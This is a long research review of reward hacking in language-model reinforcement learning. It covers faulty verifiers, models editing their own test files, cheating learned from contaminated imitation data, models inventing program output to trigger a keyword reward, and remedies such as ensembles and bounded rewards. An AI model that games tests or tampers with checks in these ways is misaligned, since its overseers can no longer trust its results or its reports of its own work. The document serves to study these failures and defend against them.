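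No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, but some with a lower ratio also survived. Bottman and Oblomkov studied such runs in logic puzzles where the model had to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 became less honest, then recovered, ending with 68% to 85% honest verdicts on the puzzles where bluffing was rewarded. By then the model's success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, which moved the ratio above 1. In a control experiment, honest attempts earned the same average reward at the start, but a lottery decided which of them were rewarded. Improving brought no extra reward, so all four of these runs collapsed.

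Raising the reward for counterexamples does not solve the problem either. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models reported most bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of the bug-free functions, down from 80% and 74% before training.

Training changed what the collapsed models reported on the logic puzzles far more than it changed their ability to tell true statements from false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training and applied it unchanged afterwards. Given one puzzle of each kind, it still ranked them correctly at least 92% of the time in all ten collapsed models.

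In the coding task, the researchers could have run tests before rewarding "correct", but they chose not to so that every faulty function would represent one that tests miss. A real reward would usually catch some of these false claims. The experiments therefore show how a policy responds to this incentive, but not how often real rewards create it.

### Tests that the policy can change

Even a perfect rule gives no protection if the policy can change what the rule applies to. This risk mainly affects agents that work with files and tools, because the problem and its test may be stored where the agent can edit them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a small version of this situation around a number game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. Its training reward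 comes from the editable test. A separate program, which the model cannot influence, computes the true reward by comparing the answer with the original problem.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to tamper with the problem or the test, while the other six got better at the game. An obvious opportunity to cheat therefore did not usually lead to cheating in models of this size trained for this long.

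The result changed when the training data included a few examples of cheating. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it to imitate solutions from a stronger one. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. Models trained on the data rarely hacked at first, with rates near zero, but several began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished with hacking rates above 96%. True reward fell as the training reward rose, so training against a programmed pass/fail check can cause over-optimisation in the full sense.

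Removing the cheating examples from the same data kept the 7-billion-parameter model's hacking near zero throughout training and gave it a higher final true reward than any other remedy the researchers tried. This makes it fairly clear that the cheating examples caused the hacking. In a separate test on three smaller models, the dataset always had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The models with 5% were the slowest to start hacking.

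The cheating also spread to other tasks. The researchers tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed them only some of the tests. A language model then checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for signs of cheating. For one coding model, the share with such signs rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. The models could not tamper in the way they had learned, so they must have learned something more general than one trick. The exact rates are less certain, because the language model's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

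These results make the errors in public training data more worrying. Rajan found 324 incorrect fixes among 5,016 rewarded solutions (6.5%) in SWE-smith, a public training set for coding agents, and 9 among 384 (2.3%) in a newer set from NVIDIA. Both shares are higher than 1.2%. However, most of the errors in NVIDIA's set were incomplete or faulty repairs, and imitating an incomplete repair may not teach a model to tamper with tests.

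In this environment, adding a learned reward reduced exploitation of the programmed one. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares training on the editable test alone with training that adds a learned reward based on demonstrations. The policy trained on the test alone soon learned to exploit it. The policy trained with the added reward hacked very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. *Right in the Right Way* cautions that the method may not always prevent hacking, and it depends on having demonstrations of mostly good behaviour.

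### When a rising pass rate hides a fall in correctness

Hacking lowers true reward only if it displaces correct work faster than the policy improves. Let p be the share of responses that pass the check, and q the share of passing responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), assuming that the check never rejects a correct one. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, correct responses fall from 54% to 48%. Moya and colleagues state the general condition for a fall at any moment:

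p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

They also identify a feedback effect. As hacks make up a larger share of the passing responses, they contribute more to each update, which favours further hacking. Learning to solve the task can counteract this if whatever makes correct responses more likely also makes hacks less likely. Otherwise hacking can start slowly and then accelerate, roughly as happened in the train puzzles.

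A developer cannot detect this from the training record alone, which looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. Researchers could measure hacking on the train puzzles, MBPP and the number game because each had a stricter check that was not part of the reward. A developer with only the training check would see a successful run in all these cases.

### How much this weakens the case for programs

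These results matter little for mathematics problems with a stored answer, because answer-matching programs rarely accept a wrong one. Khalifa and colleagues regard the match as so close to the true objective that it leaves no natural loophole. Checks on code are easier to exploit because finite tests miss many errors, and the risk is greater still when agents can access their own tests. DeepSeek-AI's view that rule-based checks resist manipulation is therefore too broad if it covers all of these tasks.

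None of this shows that a learned reward would have done better than the program. Learned judges can misjudge the same responses and make other errors too. *Veritas* also examined a model judge that scores answers in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. When the judge scored exactly the same answer twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, even at a setting meant to remove randomness. A deterministic program is consistent, so a developer who finds a mistake can correct it and confirm that the correction works. But until someone finds the mistake, the program rewards the same wrong response every time, whereas random errors tend to average out.

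More capable models can solve more tasks honestly, which reduces the benefit of cheating, but they may also find more loopholes. Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 of their puzzles to models that were already trained. GPT-5, the strongest of the three, took a shortcut on 4, GPT-5 mini on more than 80 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano on 368. But GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort and 32 at medium effort, which suggests that more thinking helped it find them. Shortcuts were also much more common on harder puzzles.

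Lack of ability cannot fully explain these differences. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 solved 50% and GPT-5 mini 44%, yet GPT-5 took one shortcut and GPT-5 mini took 59. Differences in how OpenAI trained the two models may matter more, but outsiders cannot examine them. The number game shows no clear trend with model size either. After imitating the contaminated data, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters hacked almost constantly, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly did.

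There is better evidence that stronger models can find more gaps when asked to. On the same 49 coding tasks, the newer attacker in Rajan's audit succeeded more than twice as often as the older one, although the comparison is imperfect because the newer one could see the reference fix. A well-built check can still withstand such a search. When Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 up to an hour per task to attack the graders in Terminal-Bench-Science, it failed on all 61 tasks that finished. A separate test that deliberately corrupted the reference outputs found that 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results, so this attacker had missed some gaps.

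## Which reward errors a policy learns to exploit

Some incomplete checks did almost no harm in training, while others led policies to cheat in nearly every response. To find out why, researchers have corrupted rewards on purpose, so that they know exactly which responses the reward misjudges. They then measure the policy's performance with an accurate reward that isn't used in training.

### Random and systematic errors

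A verifier's error is random if, given whether the response is correct, nothing else about the prompt or response helps predict it. It is systematic if it depends on some property of either, such as a keyword or the format of the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* because a policy can learn to use a keyword more or less often, but it cannot control when a random error occurs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise, calls a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

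Random errors weaken a pass/fail reward without changing what it favours, up to a point. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability f and rejects a correct one with probability g. On average, a correct response earns 1 − g and a wrong one earns f, so correct responses lead by

1 − f − g.

If a verifier rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones, correct responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, a lead of 0.6. If both error rates are 50%, the lead disappears and the reward carries no information about correctness. If both are higher, wrong responses earn more. According to earlier theoretical work that Egashira and colleagues summarise, training collapses when the lead is negative but can succeed completely when it is positive, so moderate noise only slows learning.

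### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward was the fraction of three unit tests that a program passed. For each group of 16 responses to a problem, they reversed every test result in the group with a fixed probability. They measured true performance on 90 other problems, without reversals. The table gives the average peak score over three to six runs.

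| Chance of reversing a group's results | Peak score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 |
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.888 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

Peak scores somewhat overstate performance because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Averaging two fixed late checkpoints gives similar results, with losses of less than one point at noise levels up to 20% and about two points at 30%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

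At 50% noise, the test results carried no information, yet the score still rose from 0.487 to 0.599. The noise did not affect one part of the reward, a penalty of 0.25 for responses without a code block. Early responses often hit the length limit before finishing, so the policy could still improve by learning to produce a program at all. Some of the gain at lower noise levels probably has the same cause.

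Training can survive this much noise because reversing a whole group's results reverses every advantage in the group. At 30% noise, three groups in ten push the policy in exactly the wrong direction and cancel three of the other seven, so the average push is 40% as strong as without noise, ignoring clipping and the format penalty. Reversing results separately for each response scrambles the ranking within a group, which seemed to do more harm. With 10% noise, the peak was 0.891 when the researchers reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed all of a response's results together, and 0.854 when they reversed single test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

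In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and added random false positives and false negatives to the pass/fail reward. False negatives reduced performance faster than false positives. Sampling more responses per prompt did not close the gap with training on clean rewards, although it should have if noise only slowed learning.

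The two error rates have equal weight in the formula 1 − f − g, so it does not explain why false negatives were worse. They may have been worse because a policy produces more correct answers as it improves. If a policy is right 70% of the time, rejecting a fifth of its correct answers makes 14% of all rewards wrong, while accepting a fifth of its wrong answers makes only 6% wrong. If this is the reason, false positives should be the bigger problem on tasks where the policy usually fails.

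Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately in exploratory single runs. The peak score was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30% and 0.781 with both at 50%. These runs cannot show which error is worse, because the researchers decided at random once per group whether to turn all passes into failures, and separately whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these changes happened, every program in the group got the same test score, which gave GRPO no information about correctness. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of updates essentially unchanged.

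Errors that stay the same throughout training can do much more damage. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against incorrect stored answers. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than after training on clean data, and no better than after training on a reward for format alone. With random stored answers, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. A wrong stored answer makes the checker reject the right answer every time the problem appears, so extra samples do not average out the error.

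But a persistent error is not always harmful. Zhang points out that the gaps in MBPP's tests are persistent, since a wrong program that passes once will always pass, yet training against those tests did almost no harm. A likely reason is that the weak tests still rewarded correct programs, whereas a wrong stored answer causes correct responses to go unrewarded.

False negatives of this persistent kind are common. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in over 38% of responses in one large maths dataset.

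### Errors that depend on the response

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic verifier errors by training two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with an accurate verifier raised the models' success rate from about 20% to 90%. They then planted various errors in the verifier and recorded the true success rate throughout training.

| Planted error | Effect on true reward |
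|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | collapse |

Here, a delay means that true reward lagged behind clean training but ended at a similar level. A plateau means that it rose but stopped before reaching that level. A collapse means that it fell, in this case almost to zero.

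Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them and still solve the problem. At first, the verifier that rejected English answers turned down almost every correct response. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Such an error can still change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways.

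False positives let the policy earn the reward without solving the problem. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about training step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so training stalled.

The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote a short program that it could not run and made up the output, so training reinforced a way of answering that was usually wrong.

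Egashira and colleagues measure this link with what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the accurate verifier, of all responses that contain the trigger. Suppose half of the responses to a problem are correct, so that correct ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If a quarter of the responses containing "python" are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

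They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common before training led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Training for correct answers could also make rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage common. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm.

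Reducing a verifier's error rate can make the outcome worse. In one version of the task, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. The researchers then restricted it to accepting errors on only one side. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. The one-sided range probably trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate, whereas accepting errors in both directions had kept its answers centred on the truth.

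These experiments used one arithmetic task and errors the researchers invented. They show that the overall error rate is a poor guide to the outcome, but they do not show how often real verifiers contain a trigger as damaging as "python".

### A graded reward with a known true value

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, ran similar tests with graded rewards on a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. The model is given an access gate, a short list of rules that allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved, the user's role and any earlier violations. It states the gate's decision and cites the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can examine all of them and find, for each decision, every minimal set of features that guarantees the outcome whatever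 the values of the others.

The exact reward combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of the minimal sets. Recall R is the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites, using whichever set gives the highest share. Apart from penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision, the reward is

2PR / (P + R).

If three features determine a decision and the model cites exactly those three, it earns a reward of 1. If it also cites five irrelevant ones, recall is still 1 but precision falls to 3/8, and the reward drops to 0.55. Arunkumar and colleagues call this a process reward because it scores the reasons behind an answer. However, the model gets only one score per explanation, so the reward is dense only in the sense that the score is graded.

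The researchers compared this reward with several flawed versions. An outcome-only check rewarded the right decision regardless of the reasons given. A sufficiency check rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to settle the decision, even if they also cited irrelevant ones. A recall-only check also did not penalize irrelevant features. Other versions made random errors in detecting whether the explanation cited each feature. One version used a language model instead of a program to identify the cited features.

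Before training, the researchers measured each version's selection error. They took pairs of explanations with different true rewards and counted how often the flawed reward scored the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. Selection error is 0 for a reward that ranks every pair correctly and 0.5 for one that ranks at random. They also recorded whether each reward's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

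They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with each reward. After initial supervised training, the model's true reward on held-out gates was 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs. A step without signal is one in which every response in the group earned the same reward.

| Training reward | Selection error | Final true reward | Steps without signal |
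|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Random errors, 30% per feature | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

Training on the exact reward raised true reward to 0.871 on average, so a finely graded score did no harm when it was accurate. The policy learned almost nothing from the outcome-only check, a programmed pass/fail reward like those in most RLVR. The model's decision was already correct nearly every time, so its responses all earned the same reward in 137 of 150 steps.

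The policy exploited the sufficiency check. In the first run, the check's score reached 0.940 on the test gates while true reward fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features, averaging 7.5 of the ten by the end, and 8.6 in the second run. Its explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have caught this padding. The recall-only check led to the same behaviour.

With the language-model judge, true reward ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. In this experiment, a policy hacked two programmed checks but not a reward that relied on a learned judge. This is a useful counterexample to any general rule that programs are safer, but it is narrow because the judge only had to identify the features that an explanation cited, and the exact program still calculated the score. Deciding whether those features were the right ones would have been much harder.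 The researchers also ran this version only once.

Random errors did far more damage here than in the MBPP experiments at the same nominal rate. An explanation involves ten features, so a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations, and the errors scramble the ranking within a group. A reward based on an outdated gate with one rule missing did no harm. It scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average but still ranked them almost correctly, and group-based training depends mostly on the ranking.

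### How well selection error predicts the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise these runs with the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the loss of true reward compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps that had a signal. The fitted value of β is 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives about 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. For random errors at 30%, which made the reward pessimistic, it gives 0.77 × 0.308 × 1 = 0.24, against an actual 0.23.

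An optimistic reward was therefore more than twice as harmful as a pessimistic one for the same amount of misranking. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic error rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic error mostly withholds reward from good behaviour. This is consistent with the finding that false negatives did more harm on GSM8K, because the false positives there were random and the policy had no trigger to learn.

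The researchers fitted the formula after the runs it describes, and its constants did not replicate when they repeated the work. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency check always reduced true reward, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the reductions ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of weights trained, and none accounted for the difference. Optimistic errors were again the more harmful kind, though how much more harmful was very uncertain.

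A further experiment suggests that a more capable model may be quicker to exploit a flaw. The sufficiency check barely reduced the true reward of a 4-billion-parameter Phi model that started at 0.672. After longer supervised training raised the model's initial reward to 0.764, the same check reduced its true reward by 0.087. No model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, and all the damage measurements come from one family of tasks.

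A test on 14 real access-control policies also showed that the "exact" reward can be calculated without error and still fail to measure what its designers meant by a good explanation. The model that had learned to pad its explanations kept doing so, citing nearly everything. Its precision tied for the lowest of any version tested, but its combined score was the highest because the formula happened to favour indiscriminate citation on these policies.

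### Errors that work on many prompts

A selection error describes how a reward ranks responses to each prompt, but training changes one set of weights shared by all prompts. Li and colleagues studied how this sharing affects hacking. They trained a transformer with 101,706 parameters to answer 64 single-digit multiplication problems with two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong string. In some versions each problem had its own wrong string, and in others many or all problems shared the same one, but the number of verifier errors was always the same.

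Each problem that accepts a wrong string pushes its probability up, and each problem that rejects it pushes the probability down. Let V be the policy's average pass rate, u the share of problems that accept the string, and suppose that the policy is equally likely to write it on every problem. Its advantage, before any scaling, is 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. The average push is

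u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

If the same wrong answer is accepted on half of the problems and the policy passes 40% of the time, the average push towards that answer is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, so it spreads. When the pass rate reaches 90%, the push is −0.4, and training on the problems where the answer is rejected makes it less common. If the answer is accepted on every problem, the push never becomes negative.

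This is a simplification, because real policies give a particular wrong answer more often on some prompts than on others. In the fuller version, u is the share of the policy's probability for the wrong answer that falls on prompts where the verifier accepts it, weighted by how strongly an update on one prompt affects another. An error is therefore more dangerous if the model already tends to make it on the prompts where the verifier accepts it.

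Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the reward accepted a different wrong string for each problem, training reduced this to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong string for all problems, the average after training was 16.0%, with a range of 2% to 56% across runs, and true accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% for separate strings. With a learning rate three times as high, hacking of the shared string increased sharply in all ten runs. To test whether shared weights were responsible, the experiment was repeated with a separate copy of the network for each problem. The effect disappeared, and accuracy with the shared string was 95.9%.

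They also compared two ways of repairing a verifier that had both kinds of error. Removing the shared string eliminated exactly as many wrong acceptances as removing all the individual strings, but accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the problem would not have been visible in the training curves. A developer who can fix only some errors should start with those that the model repeats across prompts.

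A KL penalty removed both the harm and the benefit of sharing. With individual wrong strings, a strong penalty kept the hacking rate at its initial level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it prevented training from suppressing the errors.

The experiment is very small, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers during supervised training. The direction of the effect also depends on the learning rate, since at the two highest rates even wrong strings that were accepted on only one problem became more common. But the mechanism may explain why learned judges have been so vulnerable in some runs. The judge that accepted a single brace as the correct answer had a flaw that a policy could exploit on almost any maths problem, unlike most gaps in unit tests. Programmed verifiers can also have faults that apply to every problem, such as a test file that the policy can edit. Nobody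 has yet measured how widely the errors of learned and programmed verifiers are shared across prompts in full-sized models.

### What further feedback can correct

Moya and colleagues proved that the verifier's verdicts alone cannot guarantee that a developer will detect or correct an exploitable error during training, because the training record looks the same no matter which accepted responses are wrong.

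The outcome of a run can depend heavily on the initial share of hacks among accepted responses. Moya and colleagues varied this share in a simplified simulation. At 10%, both the pass rate and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, which is over-optimisation under a fixed pass/fail reward. At 50%, correctness fell from the start.

They then tested a half-billion-parameter language model on a task of replacing a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% were wrong answers that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.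 The pass/fail optimum would have kept correct answers and hacks in roughly their initial ratio.

The remedy uses audits to check whether accepted responses are correct. The training code calculates which change in the weights would make the audited hacks less likely, removes the part of that change that would alter the overall pass rate, and applies the rest alongside the normal update. Because every accepted response is either correct or a hack, reducing hacks without changing the pass rate increases correct responses by the same amount. The model answered 97.2% of test prompts correctly when all accepted responses were audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

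This shows that a limited amount of accurate feedback can reverse severe hacking, but the conditions were favourable. There was one obvious hack, so examples of it in a quarter of responses were enough for the training code to identify what to suppress. The audits were always right, and the analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Correcting scattered errors that each affect a few prompts might require many more audits.

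Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the faulty verifier with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate verifier in one step out of ten undid most of the damage from errors that caused a plateau, but it only slowed the collapse caused by errors such as the "python" trigger. Using it in every second step prevented the collapse.

In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so its rewards no longer differed between responses and only the accurate verifier still affected training. Occasional accurate feedback can therefore restore performance without removing the behaviour that exploited the error.

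## Ways to make a reward harder to exploit

Checking every response accurately is often too expensive, and open-ended tasks may have no accurate verifier. Developers can still make a flawed reward harder to exploit, but each method below deals with only some kinds of error.

### Scoring with several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points usually agree about ordinary responses but can disagree about unusual ones. Disagreement is therefore a sign that a high score may be wrong. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. The simplest combination is the mean. A pessimistic ensemble instead takes the minimum, or subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

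score = mean − λ × variance.

The table shows these scores for three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

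Both pessimistic scores correct the mistake that only one of the five models makes, while the mean does not. None of the three scores corrects the mistake that all five models share.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested these scores in 2023 with ensembles of five reward models and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human labellers. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither pessimistic score led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when some labels were wrong. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were correct, and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong.

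Under PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing the final gold reward. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which reduced the final gold reward substantially.

The five models shared a pretrained network and all their training data. They differed only in the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data, so a bias in the labels would probably affect them all. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that correlated errors can persist in an ensemble. They cite the five-model study and one by Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

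Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three combinations from one formula,

score = −β ln( average of e^(−r/β) ),

where the average is over the models' scores r. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the mean less the variance divided by 2β. This approximation is poor when one model disagrees strongly with the rest. For the second answer in the table, β = 1 gives 0.42, whereas the variance version gives −0.28, which is lower than any of the five scores. The variance penalty can therefore be harsher than taking the minimum, and might reject a good answer that one model happens to rate very highly.

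Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less, such as giving one shared network several output layers or averaging the weights of several models into one. An averaged model produces only one score, so it gives no measure of disagreement.

Pessimism can also be based on how unusual a response is, rather than on ensemble disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) selects best-of-n samples by their reward minus an uncertainty estimate designed to be large for untypical responses. This could catch errors that every ensemble member shares, if they occur in unusual responses, but it could also penalise good answers for being original. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that giving less weight to uncertain rewards reduced hacking by 93.6%, but the experiments used simple grid worlds, so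 the result is weak evidence about language models.

Training a model more conservatively on existing data may worsen reward hacking once reinforcement learning begins. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports this effect in a reasoning model.

### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

To keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, a developer can collect new comparisons from the current policy, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b ln d), to estimate the benefit. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, and each follows the same curve, one round earns (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). The total for k rounds is

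R = d(a − b ln d) + b d ln k,

so retraining adds b d ln k. With the earlier example values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, a single run to d = 12 ends past its peak with a gold reward of 1.24. Splitting the same distance into four rounds would add 3.33.

The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, four rounds of 9 nats each would end 144 nats from the reference policy. The formula also implies that k rounds make the peak k times as high, which cannot hold indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down for very short rounds. Retraining leaves the a term unchanged, so it does not reduce the loss that they attribute to regressional Goodhart.

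*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a test of four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold reward model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. After one round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

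Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best results. Using only the newest comparisons still improved on the first round with the same amount of data, so the new outputs themselves helped. With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining the models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of their scores came close to pooling the data.

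The policy's starting point mattered even more. Restarting from the original supervised model in each round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two. Starting from a blend of earlier weights improved results gradually but could not recover runs that had already over-optimised badly.

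These experiments do not directly test the b d ln k estimate. The estimate describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, which was the least successful option here. But it assumes short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each. A developer who wants to continue from the previous policy should probably stop each round before the true reward falls.

Retraining also depends on the new labels being right. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. Wolf and colleagues could not observe this, because they used the same gold model to produce the labels and measure the outcome.

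### Limiting what a high score can earn

Instead of correcting a reward model's errors, a developer can limit how much the policy gains from them. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt and apply the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model:

reward = σ(r − r_ref).

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to the reference response, so it cannot exceed 1.

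Suppose a good response beats the reference by 3 points and an overrated one beats it by 6. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, optimising the raw scores would multiply the odds of the overrated response relative to the good one by e^30, or about ten trillion. A sigmoid turns the scores into rewards of 0.953 and 0.998, which reduces the factor to about 1.6. The ranking is still wrong, so best-of-n would still choose the overrated response, but reinforcement learning would favour it much less.

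The next table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PPO for one pass through the training data. DeepSeek-V3 judged its responses against the model's responses from before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 |
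| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 |

Clipping the reward to a moving band failed, probably because the band rises with the policy's scores and so never sets a lasting ceiling. Using the logarithm of the sigmoid, which has a ceiling but no floor, avoided a collapse, but the trained policy still finished below the original model, so a ceiling alone was not enough. In a separate test, however, lowering a fixed ceiling on the raw score raised the win rate.

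The gap between the raw score and the sigmoid probably exaggerates how much exploitation the ceiling prevented. The results are from the end of training, and the raw-score policy may have been much better earlier. Very large rewards also make PPO's value function harder to train, so part of the improvement comes from more stable training. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit under GRPO, which has no value function. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also undo some of the sigmoid's compression.

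### Splitting a judgement into criteria

With a rubric reward, a language model checks whether a response meets each criterion written for the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* is among the papers that brought this approach to tasks without a checkable answer. The usual reward is the weight of the desirable criteria met plus the weight of the undesirable ones avoided, divided by the total weight. For example, a medical answer might earn 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for giving the dose and 2 for avoiding unsupported claims. An answer that omits only the dose gets a reward of (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

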